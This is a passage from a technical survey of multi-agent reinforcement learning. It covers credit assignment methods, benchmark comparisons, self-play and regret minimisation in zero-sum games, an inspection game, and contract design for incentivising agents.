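Rashid and colleagues note that QMIX can't exactly represent a task in which an agent's best action depends on what others do at the same moment, as in a stag hunt.

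QTRAN, the method of Son and colleagues, learns an unrestricted value for the joint action alongside a VDN-style sum of the agents' values. The sum must equal the joint value for the joint action the agents would choose, and be at least as high as the joint value for every other one. It can be badly wrong for those other actions as long as it is highest for the best joint action. In the table above, the agents' values for A were 3.84 and 4.16, which add up to the correct 8. The sum for A with B was about 6.1 when the true reward is −12, but the agents still chose A.

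Son and colleagues also tested the methods on a hunting game in which two predators catching prey together earn 1, and a lone predator is penalised. With four predators and penalties of 1 or more, VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey. A stricter version of QTRAN learned to hunt, but the basic version never reached a positive score at the largest penalty. Although QTRAN can represent the right answer, Rashid and colleagues report that it does poorly on complex tasks because it can only approximate its conditions there.

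### Evaluating agents with a shared critic

Actor-critic methods use an actor, the policy that chooses the agent's actions, and a critic, which estimates how good a situation or action is. The agents need only their actors after training, so the critic can be centralised.

COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, uses such a critic to assign credit. It compares the value of what the team did with the average value if one agent had followed its usual policy and everyone else had done the same as before:

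advantage of i = Q(s, a) − Σ_b πᵢ(b) Q(s, a with i's action replaced by b)

Here s is the state, a is the joint action and πᵢ(b) is the probability that agent i picks action b. In the warehouse, suppose robot 1 goes to A or C with equal probability while robots 2 and 3 go to A and B. The critic estimates a value of 16 if robot 1 goes to A and 20 if it goes to C, so the average is 18. Going to A therefore scores 16 − 18 = −2, and going to C scores 20 − 18 = +2. This resembles a difference reward, but it compares the agent's action with its usual behaviour instead of its absence, and it needs no second simulation. It needs an accurate critic, however, and Rashid and colleagues consider a fully centralised one impractical for more than a handful of agents.

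MADDPG gives each agent its own critic, which takes every agent's observations and actions as input. The agents can therefore have different rewards, and their actions can be continuous, such as a steering angle. Each critic's input grows with the number of agents.

MAPPO trains every agent with PPO and a shared critic that estimates the value of the current situation. If the agents share a reward, they all receive much the same signal after a good or bad result. The critic reduces noise by accounting for how promising the situation already was, but it doesn't separate the agents' contributions. MAPPO can also handle a separate reward for each agent. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026), a study of carbon prices and the power sector, uses a shared critic with a separate output for each agent and rescales the agents' rewards, which differ in size.

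According to *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025), a centralised critic can also let one agent's poor play distort the signal that trains the others. DOP addresses this by building the critic from a linear combination of individual critics, which keeps each agent's mistakes separate. FACMAC combines the individual critics more flexibly. It can drop QMIX's monotonicity constraint because the actors choose the actions, so each agent's highest-valued action doesn't have to be part of the best joint action.

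### Several equally good plans

Agents can fail to coordinate even when each is credited correctly. In the warehouse, the firm earns 20 whether robot 1 takes A and robot 2 takes C, or the other way round. When both robots are at A, each one's difference reward shows that moving to C would add 4 to the total if the other stays. If both move at once, nobody collects A and the total falls from 16 to 10. Returning to A would then add 10 if the other stays at C, so both may go back.

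Chance usually breaks the tie, so a team that trains together settles on one plan. But coordination can fail again when the principal combines agents from different training runs. If robot 1 learned to take A in one run and robot 2 learned to take A in another, the firm is back to 16, even though each robot's original team performed perfectly.

The principal may also prefer one plan for a reason the shared reward omits, such as its staff finding that plan easier to follow. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes guiding a single agent and letting the others adapt. The guided agent receives the task reward plus a reward for a second goal, while the others receive only the task reward. In the warehouse, giving robot 1 a bonus of 0.5 for collecting A would make it prefer the plan in which it collects A, and robot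 2's best response would be to take C.

In the implementation, an additional neural network takes as input the guided agent's observations and its progress on the second goal, and its output feeds into that agent's value estimates. The theoretical argument uses diagrams that show which decisions depend on which others. Without guidance, each agent needs to know the other's policy before it can choose its own, so the problem is circular. In the model of the guided case, this circularity disappears, and the agents' policies can be worked out in order.

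Liu and colleagues tested this in a navigation game and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and exchange limited hints. The second goal in Hanabi was to follow a convention that human players use. Guided teams followed it consistently. Unguided teams rarely did, but they had no reward for doing so. Two other comparisons are more informative. Teams given a plain bonus without the additional network also followed the convention but had lower task scores. Guiding every agent gave similar task scores but often failed to achieve the second goal. In the navigation game, guidance also raised independent Q-learners to about the level of VDN.

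The method assumes that the designer knows how the agents' decisions depend on one another and that the second goal doesn't conflict with the first. The researchers always guided one fixed agent, so they have not shown how to choose which agent to guide. In a large warehouse, a robot that few others meet would probably be a poor choice.

### How the two families compare

Battles in the game StarCraft II were the main test around 2020, and QMIX did better in them than independent Q-learning, VDN and COMA. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues argue in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) that researchers relied too heavily on such games, because many kinds of teamwork require different skills from fighting scripted opponents. They compared 11 algorithms on tasks without opponents, and the table shows some of the average scores (higher is better).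 QPLEX is a more flexible successor to QMIX, and MAA2C is a simpler method with a centralised critic.

| Task | Agents | QMIX | QPLEX | MAPPO | MAA2C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging, 12 × 12 grid | 2 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Foraging, 20 × 20 grid | 5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Unlocking rooms | 4 | −211 | −652 | −136 | −282 |
| Unlocking rooms | 6 | −3,462 | −5,184 | −494 | −547 |
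| Cooperative Pong | 2 | 199.6 | 197.8 | 13.2 | −0.3 |

Value decomposition did well with two agents and usually fell behind as teams grew. In Cooperative Pong, where two agents keep a ball in play using images of the screen, it outperformed the other methods by a wide margin. COMA was among the weakest methods overall, despite having the most explicit credit assignment of the methods compared. On the foraging tasks, QMIX took about 8 hours to train on average and MAPPO about 2.

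The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents, because the five-agent foraging task also has a larger grid. Papadopoulos and colleagues mostly used default settings, so careful tuning might change the ranking of the algorithms. Every algorithm failed on one kitchen task, in which two cooks have to work around a ring-shaped room.

Other recent results make it hard to recommend MAPPO without testing. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) trained four robots in a simulated warehouse, where MAPPO averaged 0.12 deliveries per episode and independent PPO averaged 2.7. MAPPO's robots rarely got in each other's way, but only because they did so little. Papadopoulos and colleagues, however, trained their implementation of MAPPO for the same 40 million steps in a harder version of the warehouse, and it earned an average return of 4.1 from deliveries. They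 scored the best policy from late in training, which explains some of the gap, but differences in implementation can clearly matter as much as the choice of algorithm. In *TABX* (2026), a battle simulator, independent PPO also beat MAPPO in three scenarios, although both did well in most.

Teams that earn nearly the same total reward can also differ in how well their agents coordinate. Cardei and colleagues compared pairs of methods on tasks where agents divide up jobs, and found 121 pairs whose returns differed by at most 1%. In 38 of these pairs, one team lost at least twice as many turns as the other because several agents had picked the same job. Penalising such clashes reduced them by 22% for one method, 12% for QMIX and 4% for independent Q-learning, and changed the task return by less than 0.4%. A firm that pays for its robots' wear or electricity would care about this difference,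 so it should include those expenses in the reward or at least measure them.

### Larger teams, longer tasks and changing members

Geng, Pateria and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning for large agent teams and long-horizon tasks*, still count large teams and long tasks among the field's open problems. Adding agents gives a team more workers but also creates more conflicts between them. When Cardei and colleagues enlarged their teams, agents picked the same job more often, and the return rose with some algorithms but not others.

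Long tasks add a second credit problem, because the team has to work out when the actions that led to a reward happened, as well as which agent took them. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value. In the warehouse tasks, a robot earns nothing until it has found a shelf and delivered it, so an untrained team may go a long time without any reward to learn from.

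Most of these methods use networks that expect a fixed list of agents, an assumption that fails when agents join or leave. Saleh Abadi and Soh (2025), in *Challenges in Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Agent Systems*, trained MAPPO and a deep Q-learner to fight fires on a 3 × 3 grid. In different versions, agents left to recharge, new fires started, or equipment wore out. Each change lowered the average reward, and all three together lowered it most. Training also became less stable and took about 1.2 times as long.

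Saleh Abadi and Soh attribute the losses to misassigned credit, but their experiment doesn't establish this, because a team with one member away recharging will put out fewer fires however well it has learned. They also cite an earlier experiment in which removing one agent lengthened a task by about 50% and removing two nearly tripled it. A team of three would slow down by about that much just from having fewer workers. A better test would compare the depleted team with one trained at the smaller size from the start.

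### When team training is the right choice

Team training suits a principal that owns all the agents, can write its objective as a reward, and has a simulator or records that show what every agent saw and did. A firm with its own warehouse robots is the clearest case. VDN or QMIX is a reasonable first choice for a small team with a short list of actions, unless half-coordinated actions are much worse than doing nothing. For larger teams, MAPPO or MAA2C is the better choice based on the 2025 results, with independent PPO as a baseline. If the firm can rerun its simulator with one robot missing, difference rewards are worth trying with any of these methods.

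Giving every agent the same reward also gives every agent the same omissions, such as the vase that the box-carrying robot's reward left out.

The principal can't use this approach when other people own the agents. A city can't replace the reward in a driver's navigation app with one for reducing the average journey time, and a rival firm won't hand over its robots' observations to train a shared critic. Even an owner that agreed to train its agent for the common good could later retrain it for its own profit.

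## Training agents whose rewards are opposed

Some principals want their agents to compete. For example, a museum can train a security robot against a second agent that tries to steal, giving the two opposite rewards. As the thief improves, the guard has to improve too. The same methods suit a principal whose agent will face real opponents, such as rival bidders. They also have stronger guarantees than any available for agents whose interests partly agree.

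### The minimax value

Suppose the museum has two rooms. Each night the guard watches one and the thief enters one. If the thief enters the unwatched room, it gains 6 from room A or 3 from room B, and the guard loses the same amount. Otherwise, both get 0. If the guard watches A with probability p, the thief's expected gain is 6(1 − p) from A and 3p from B. These are equal when p is 2/3, and the thief then gets 2 on average whichever room it enters. The thief can also guarantee an average of 2 by entering A with probability 1/3. The guard then loses 3 × 2/3 = 2 on average if it watches A and 6 × 1/3 = 2 if it watches B.

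John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has such a number, the minimax value v. If x and y are the two agents' probabilities and u(x, y) is the first agent's expected payoff:

max over x of min over y of u(x, y) = min over y of max over x of u(x, y) = v

The equation means that neither agent loses anything by revealing its probabilities first. An equilibrium strategy guarantees an agent the value of the game against any opponent, so the principal can train for it without knowing whom the agent will meet. If a game has several equilibria, agents using strategies from different ones are still in equilibrium, so two equilibrium players from separate training runs cannot clash the way warehouse robots can.

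For a small game, a linear program finds minimax strategies quickly. Littman's minimax-Q algorithm extends the idea to Markov games by replacing the value of the best next action in the Q-learning update with the minimax value of the next state.

The guarantee is cautious. If the thief enters B every night, the equilibrium guard still loses 2 on average, while a guard that noticed the habit and always watched B would lose nothing.

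### Self-play

In self-play, an agent trains against a copy of itself. The copies play a batch of games, a learning algorithm makes the winning actions more likely, and the updated policy plays both sides of the next batch. The opponent is therefore always about as good as the agent, and the principal needs no human experts.

Training an agent to beat its latest copy works well in chess and Go, where every position has a best move that stays best even if the opponent expects it. Rock-paper-scissors has no such move, so an agent trained this way cycles through the three actions without improving. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that some value-based learners can't randomise. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust action probabilities directly, can randomise, but without correction they tend to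 cycle or behave chaotically.

The usual correction is to damp the learning. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), for example, picks the new policy that maximises

expected value − α × (distance from a reference policy) − (1/η) × (distance from the current policy)

The reference is often uniformly random play. The first penalty keeps the agent from committing to one action, and the second limits the size of each step. PPO's bonus for randomness and its clipping are rough equivalents of these penalties. But if α stays large, the agents settle on the wrong strategies. In the museum example, the thief would enter the two rooms about equally often, when it should enter B twice as often as A.

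### Building up a population

An agent can instead train against many past policies. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each agent plays a best response to the average of its opponent's past play. Garrido-Merchán ran it on matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. After 20,000 rounds each agent had played heads 50.25% of the time, close to the equilibrium of 50%. But in each round, each agent's current policy was certain to play one particular side, so an opponent that knew that policy could have won every time. The principal therefore has to deploy the average policy, not the latest one. Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) stores this average in a second network, which learns to imitate the agent's past play.

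Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) choose more carefully which past policies to train against. In rock-paper-scissors, the method could run as follows:

1. The population contains only "always rock". The best response is paper, so the method adds it.
2. In the small game between rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time. The best response is scissors, so the method adds that too.
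3. In the game among all three, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new policy does better against this mixture, so the method stops.

In a larger game each policy is a neural network, and finding one best response takes a full training run. Fictitious play and the method behind PSRO provably approach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if every best response is exact, but they may need a great many rounds. AlphaStar, a program for the video game StarCraft II, used a more elaborate population called a league, in which some agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others.

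### Regret

A third approach avoids computing best responses. After T rounds, an agent's regret is the difference between what its best single action would have earned and what it did earn:

Regret = max over a of [u(a, b₁) + … + u(a, b_T)] − [u(a₁, b₁) + … + u(a_T, b_T)]

Here aₜ and bₜ are the agent's and the opponent's actions in round t. A learning rule is "no-regret" if its average regret per round falls toward zero whatever the opponent does.

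An agent using regret matching, a rule by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, keeps a running total for each action of how much more reward that action would have earned than the actions it actually played. It then plays each action with probability proportional to its total, treating negative totals as zero. The table shows three rounds of rock-paper-scissors for an unlucky agent, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1.

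| Round | Agent | Opponent | Totals for rock, paper, scissors | Next probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | Scissors | Rock | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | Paper | Scissors | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In round 2, for example, the agent lost 1 with scissors. Rock would have tied, so rock's total rises by 1, and paper would have won, so paper's total rises by 2. After three rounds the agent has lost 3, while any fixed action would have broken even, so its regret is 3. Over T rounds, regret grows at most in proportion to √T, so the average regret per round shrinks as T increases.

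Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), long the standard method for poker, applies a regret-minimising rule separately at each decision point, using only what the player knows there. It weights the results so that low regret at each point gives low regret in the whole game.

An agent that can't see its opponent's actions may learn far more slowly. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds on a proof that regret over K episodes of H steps can then grow as √(2^H × K), or as K if that is smaller. With 30-step episodes, average regret might not start to fall until after a billion episodes. Regret grows much more slowly in the paper's results because it is measured against an easier benchmark, the minimax value when the opponent may use only policies it has actually played. This regret grows roughly as √K if the opponent never changes and at worst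 as K^(2/3).

### Exploitability

Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium by adding up what each agent could gain by switching to a best response while the other's policy stays fixed. Suppose two agents each play rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Either agent could gain an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round by always playing paper, so the exploitability is 0.2. Many researchers, including Rudolph and colleagues, divide the total by two.

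Exploitability also explains why no-regret learning works in zero-sum games. Suppose one agent has averaged g per round and the other −g. Against the second agent's average policy, the first agent's best fixed action earns g plus the first agent's average regret. Against the first agent's average policy, the second agent's best fixed action earns −g plus the second agent's average regret. When these payoffs are added, g and −g cancel, so the exploitability of the average policies equals the sum of the average regrets. If each average regret is 0.01, the most each agent could gain by deviating alone from the average policies adds up to 0.02.

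In a small game, a program can compute best responses exactly by working through every possible line of play. Rudolph and colleagues did this for five games with millions of decision points each, including versions of tic-tac-toe in which the players can't see each other's moves. Each calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds. In larger games, researchers freeze the trained policy and train a new opponent against it. The new opponent's winnings are only a lower bound, because a better opponent might win more. *NashDreamer* (2026) trained ten such opponents for each policy and reported the strongest one's result. In one setting, the ten opponents' average result was worse than the value the frozen policies already achieved, a clear sign that the opponents needed more training. A principal can run the same check before accepting an agent.

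### Which methods do best with hidden information

Rudolph and colleagues ran 7,000 training runs on games with hidden information to compare three policy-gradient methods (PPO, its variant PPG, and MMD) with one deep-learning version each of fictitious play, PSRO and CFR. None of the game-theoretic methods beat the policy-gradient ones. NFSP, the version of fictitious play, sometimes came close, while PSRO and the CFR-based method were mostly far behind. Researchers had built these game-theoretic methods because many believed, for about a decade, that plain self-play would fail in such games.

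Rudolph and colleagues had predicted this result, so they gave every algorithm the same number of random settings to try and published all the runs. Their evidence still has gaps because four of the five games are similar, training stopped after 10 million steps, and dozens of newer versions of PSRO might do better.

Damped self-play can also perform poorly without tuning. *GARIP* (2026) compared several methods at their default settings on Leduc poker, a tiny version of poker. MMD, which uses a fixed reference policy, reached an exploitability of 0.55. GARIP's own method, which uses a running average as its reference, reached 0.074, and CFR reached 0.116 in the same 3,000 iterations. Random play scores about 4.75 on this scale; *BluffJAX* (2026) reports half that figure because it halves exploitability. Tuning would probably narrow these gaps, and numerical precision matters more in tiny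 games than in large ones.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) improved PPO by removing a source of noise. PPO evaluates an action partly by what happens later, which depends on the agents' later random choices. In a single-agent task, that randomness usually fades as the agent learns, but a good poker player has to keep randomising. The paper's method, VRPO, averages over the possible later actions instead. It lowered exploitability by more than 15% compared with tuned versions of PPO and similar methods, and used about 5% more computation.

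Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, used self-play to train a program called Ataraxos at Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces that the other can't identify. Training began with strong damping and large updates, then used less damping and smaller updates. Before each move, Ataraxos also guesses the hidden pieces and plays out possible continuations. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Training cost a few thousand dollars, and the reinforcement learning used about 1/500th as much computing as an earlier program that never reached the level of the top humans. Zewe (2026), in *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, reports that *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

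*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports a similar result in a strategy game with a hidden map. The agent trained only against its current self for seven days on four GPUs, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

These matches show that Ataraxos is very strong against people, but they don't measure how exploitable it is. Niemeijer's match was a fairly demanding test, because he earned money for each win and could adapt to Ataraxos over three weeks, while it could not adapt to him. An opponent trained to beat it might still find weaknesses. For a principal with two competing agents, damped policy-gradient self-play is now the sensible first choice, followed by a search for exploits.

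### When interests only partly conflict

Most of these guarantees fail when the agents' rewards are not exactly opposed. In the stag hunt, strategies from different equilibria don't form an equilibrium when combined, and the principal cares which equilibrium the agents reach. Two agents that always hunt hare have no regret, because a lone stag hunter gets 0, yet they earn half of what they would if both hunted stag. Payments can sometimes steer no-regret learners to the better outcome.

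No-regret learning still guarantees a weaker outcome called a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no agent could earn more on average by always playing one action while the others played as before. Such a pattern can include plainly bad choices. In the game below, both agents face the same payoffs, so the table shows only one agent's.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
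| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent plays A** | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent plays B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent plays C** | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Suppose the agents alternate between both playing A and both playing B, earning 3 each on average. Always playing A would earn 2, always playing B 1, and always playing C 2, so neither agent has any regret. Yet C is better than B whatever the partner does. Regret matching would eventually drop B, but the no-regret guarantee alone doesn't require it.

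The link between regret and exploitability also fails here. If each agent independently played A and B half the time, it would earn 1.5, not 3, so the cancellation used in zero-sum games no longer applies. Fictitious play also loses its general guarantee, although Garrido-Merchán notes that it still works when the agents have identical interests.

A better learning rule won't fully solve the problem of agents failing to reach equilibrium. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game if each agent adjusts smoothly to the others' current behaviour without using their payoffs. Rules that search at random can get around this limit, but they may take an extremely long time.

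Finding a Nash equilibrium is hard even when all the payoffs are known. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that the problem is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast method for finding it. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this to games with only two players. Finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard, which is probably harder still. Making the payoffs add up to zero doesn't help when there are three or more agents, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if you add a passive third player whose payoff cancels out the other two.

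Population methods can still be useful if the designer chooses which equilibrium to train against. *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025) found that a version of PSRO converged faster in a bargaining game when it trained against subgame-perfect equilibria, which exclude empty threats, than against ordinary Nash equilibria.

### An inspection game

A principal can be one of the opposed players. Suppose it pays an agent 5 for work worth 10 to the principal. Working takes effort that the agent would give up 2 to avoid. The principal can pay 1 for an audit, and if it catches the agent shirking, it withholds the 5. The first number in each cell is the principal's payoff.

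| | Agent works | Agent shirks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Principal audits** | 4, 3 | −1, 0 |
| **Principal doesn't audit** | 5, 3 | −5, 5 |

If the agent always works, the principal saves money by not auditing. The agent then gains by shirking, which makes auditing worthwhile again. No pair of fixed choices is stable, so at equilibrium both sides randomise, each at the rate that makes the other indifferent. If the principal audits with probability p, the agent gets 3 by working and 5(1 − p) by shirking, which are equal when p is 0.4. If the agent shirks with probability q, the principal gets 4 − 5q by auditing and 5 − 10q by not auditing, which are equal when q is 0.2. Each side earns 3 on average. Two learning agents in these roles would tend to cycle, with audits rising after a spell of shirking and falling once the work improves.

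Raising the penalty lowers the audit rate but doesn't change how often the agent shirks. Suppose a caught agent must also pay a fine of 5 to a third party. Shirking now earns 5 − 10p, so the audit rate falls to 0.2. The principal's payoffs haven't changed, so the agent still shirks 20% of the time and the principal still earns 3. Cheaper audits do reduce shirking. If an audit costs 0.5, the agent shirks only 10% of the time.

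The principal does better if it can commit to an audit rate. If it announces that it will audit slightly more than 40% of the time, the agent's best response is to work, and the principal earns almost 4.6. The fine now helps too, because it cuts the necessary rate to just over 20% and raises the principal's payoff to almost 4.8. This depends on the agent believing that the principal will keep paying for audits that never catch anyone.

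## Paying agents by outcome: contracts

In the inspection game, the principal spends money on audits. It could instead leave the work unobserved and pay for results, as the gold mine's owner did with a bonus for a find. The principal must then find the cheapest contract that produces the behaviour it needs.

### The cheapest payments for an action

In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, an agent can either work or shirk. Working costs the agent 0.8 and gives a good outcome with probability 0.9, while shirking costs nothing and gives a good outcome with probability 0.1. A good outcome is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the principal, and a bad one is worth nothing. The principal can't see which action the agent takes, and its payments to the agent can't be negative.

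Let g be the payment for a good outcome and b the payment for a bad one. The agent has reason to work if

0.9g + 0.1b − 0.8 ≥ 0.1g + 0.9b

which simplifies to g ≥ b + 1. The cheapest contract therefore pays 1 for a good outcome and nothing for a bad one. The principal earns 0.9 × (14/9 − 1) = 0.5 on average, compared with 0.16 if it offers no contract and the agent shirks. A principal that could see the action would pay 0.8 for work and earn 0.6. The missing 0.1 goes to the agent, which gets 0.9 on average for work that costs it 0.8.

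With more actions and outcomes, the principal can find the payments with a linear program. To induce an action a*, it chooses the payments b(o) that

minimise Σ P(o | a*) b(o)

subject to Σ P(o | a*) b(o) − c(a*) ≥ Σ P(o | a) b(o) − c(a) for every other action a, and b(o) ≥ 0 for every outcome o

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o after action a, c(a) is the action's cost to the agent, and the sums run over outcomes. The principal solves one such program for each action, then induces the action with the largest expected reward minus expected payment. This is Grossman and Hart's procedure for a risk-neutral agent. No payment for outcomes can make the agent prefer an action if a less costly one gives exactly the same outcome probabilities.

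The solution usually leaves the agent indifferent between two actions, as in the example. Economists assume that the agent then does what the principal prefers, but a real principal would have to pay slightly more to ensure this.

### Contracts over several steps

Ivanov and colleagues extend this to longer tasks with a principal-agent Markov decision process. In each state, the principal offers a contract, and the agent sees it and takes an action hidden from the principal. The outcome determines both the payment and the next state, so the agent has to consider how its action affects later contracts as well as the current payment.

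Their algorithm alternates between the two sides, starting from any set of contracts, such as paying nothing anywhere:

1. Hold the principal's contracts fixed and find the agent's best response in every state to every contract it might be offered there, assuming that later contracts stay as they are.
2. Hold those responses fixed and find the principal's best contract in every state.
3. Repeat until the contracts stop changing.

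If the steps run from 0 to T, the algorithm needs at most T + 1 rounds. After one round, the contracts for the last step are correct because nothing follows them. In the second round, the agent therefore has correct expectations about the last step, which makes the contracts for the step before it correct too, and so on back to the start. The result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so the principal would still choose the same contracts after reaching any state.

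In tasks with no fixed end, the algorithm can cycle. In one example, the agent has to spend effort worth 1 to have a good chance of leaving a state, and the principal earns 1.5 when the agent leaves. The principal calculates that a payment of 1.25 for leaving is enough. But that offer makes the state more attractive, so the agent now needs 1.65 to try to leave it. That is more than the principal wants to pay, so it withdraws the offer, and the required payment falls back to 1.25.

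For tasks too large to solve exactly, Ivanov and colleagues use Q-learning and split the principal's problem in two. One neural network learns the value to the principal of inducing each action in each state, assuming the principal pays no more than necessary. The linear program then computes the payments. A second network estimates the agent's return from each action, excluding the current payment, and these estimates replace the agent's costs in the program. Adding the expected payment to each estimate shows how the agent would respond to any contract, even one it has never seen.

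They tested this on three randomly generated decision trees with 1,023 states each, where the exact solution is known. Against an agent that responds perfectly, the learned contracts earned the principal about 2% less than the best possible. The principal chose the right action to induce in only about 90% of states, so most of its errors were probably in states it rarely reached or where the choice made little difference. The method assumes the principal can consult the agent's value estimates during training. A firm that trains a simulated copy of the agent can do this, but a principal facing someone else's agent usually can't.

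### Threats and commitment

In the three-state version of the example, the agent makes the same choice twice. The second state depends on whether the first outcome is good or bad, but the costs, probabilities and rewards are the same in all three states.

The solution works backward from the last step. In either final state, the principal pays 1 for a good outcome and earns 0.5, and the agent earns 0.1. Both final states are worth the same to the agent, so it has no extra reason to work at the first step, and the principal has to pay 1 there too. The principal's total value is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and the agent's is 0.2.

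Now suppose the principal announces in advance that it will pay nothing in the second step if the first outcome is bad. The agent then expects 0.1 from the second step after a good outcome and nothing after a bad one, so a payment of 0.9 is enough to make it work at the first step. Ivanov and colleagues give the principal's new value as

0.9 × (14/9 − 0.9 + 0.5) = 1.04

This leaves out what the principal still earns after a bad first outcome, when the unpaid agent shirks but gets a good result one time in ten. Including those earnings brings the value to about 1.056. The threat saves the principal 0.09 in payments on average, but the principal loses about 0.034 because the agent no longer works after a bad first outcome.

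This is a Stackelberg equilibrium, and it depends on a commitment that the principal may have reason to break. An agent that works still has a 10% chance of a bad first outcome, after which the principal would earn 0.16 by carrying out the threat but 0.5 by offering the usual contract. An agent that expects the principal to give in will shirk at the first step, because a payment of 0.9 isn't enough without the threat.

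| First-step payment and threat | Principal's value | Agent's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment of 1, no threat | 1 | 0.2 |
| Payment of 0.9, agent believes the threat and principal carries it out | 1.056 | 0.1 |
| Payment of 0.9, agent doesn't believe the threat and principal gives in | 0.57 | 0.19 |

The principal stands to gain about 0.06 if the agent believes the threat and to lose about 0.43 if it doesn't. The risk is greater with learning agents, which sometimes shirk by mistake or to explore, triggering a punishment that hurts both sides. For these reasons, Ivanov and colleagues prefer the subgame-perfect solution. They also prove that such threats gain the principal nothing if it can see the agent's actions, because it then pays the agent exactly what the work costs it, leaving the agent no surplus to lose.

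### Making cooperation dominant

With several agents, a contract can pay each one according to what they all do. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates gives up 5 − 3 = 2 by cooperating too. If its partner defects, it gives up 1 − 0 = 1. Those are the cheapest payments that make cooperation at least as good as defection in both cases:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
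| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 + 2, 3 + 2 | 0 + 1, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 + 1 | 1, 1 |

When both cooperate, the principal pays 4 in all. It never has to pay the 1 it promised a lone cooperator, but without that promise the game would become a stag hunt, with mutual defection still an equilibrium. These amounts leave the agents indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the principal should add a little to each payment.

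Whether 4 is a good price depends on how the principal values money. Mutual cooperation raises the agents' total reward from 2 to 6, so the payments equal the entire gain. This is specific to these payoffs: if a lone defector gets 4, the payments total 2 and the gain is still 4. If the principal counts its payments as income for the agents, they are only a transfer, and cooperation yields a net gain of 4 in both cases. Ivanov and colleagues weight a unit of the agents' own rewards ten times as heavily as a unit paid out, so their principal first maximises welfare and then minimises the payments needed to achieve it.

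Ivanov and colleagues take the idea of dominant-strategy payments from "k-implementation", a 2003 proposal by Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, where k is the amount actually paid. Calculating the exact payments in a Markov game would take too much computation, because they would depend on the other agents' whole policies. Ivanov and colleagues therefore assume that each agent either follows or ignores the principal's advice for a whole episode.

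### A paying principal in the Coin Game

Their main experiment used the Coin Game on a 7 × 7 grid with episodes of 50 steps. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. The principal used value decomposition to learn which actions to recommend, and it learned from simulated agents how much it would have to pay for each action. It then faced new agents that each learned independently from scratch. These agents saw the recommendations and received a payment whenever they followed one.

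Total welfare came close to that of agents trained to maximise it directly. The principal paid out just over 30% of welfare, and the new agents followed its advice in 80% to 90% of states. When the researchers held one agent's policy fixed, the other earned about as much by following the advice as by using the policy it had learned. This test rules out only improvements that ordinary Q-learners would find.

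Ivanov and colleagues also tried a simpler scheme with the same budget, which paid each agent a constant share of the other's earnings. It achieved considerably lower welfare. A constant share pays too much in states where an agent would have cooperated anyway and too little in states where taking the other's coin is most tempting.

The principal in this experiment sees every action, so the hidden-action problem doesn't arise. *Multi-Agent Contract Design* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2023) studies hidden actions with several agents when the principal can see each agent's own result, as a firm can see each salesperson's sales. Each agent's payments can then be calculated separately, and the hard part is choosing which combination of actions to induce. If extra effort by one agent makes the others' effort more valuable, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best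 payoff, under standard assumptions in complexity theory. An exact solution becomes possible under a further condition on how actions affect results. If each agent's effort adds less the more the others do, an efficient algorithm can get about 63% of the best expected reward, minus a small error. A firm with a few agents can try every combination, so these limits matter mainly for large teams.

### Contracts between the agents

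Agents can also make contracts with each other, without an outside principal. Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) add a negotiation to the Markov game in *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. According to Ivanov and colleagues, in the 2023 version one agent proposes a contract before the episode begins, and the others vote on it. The contract moves reward between agents under stated conditions. If the others reject it, all the agents play the original game.

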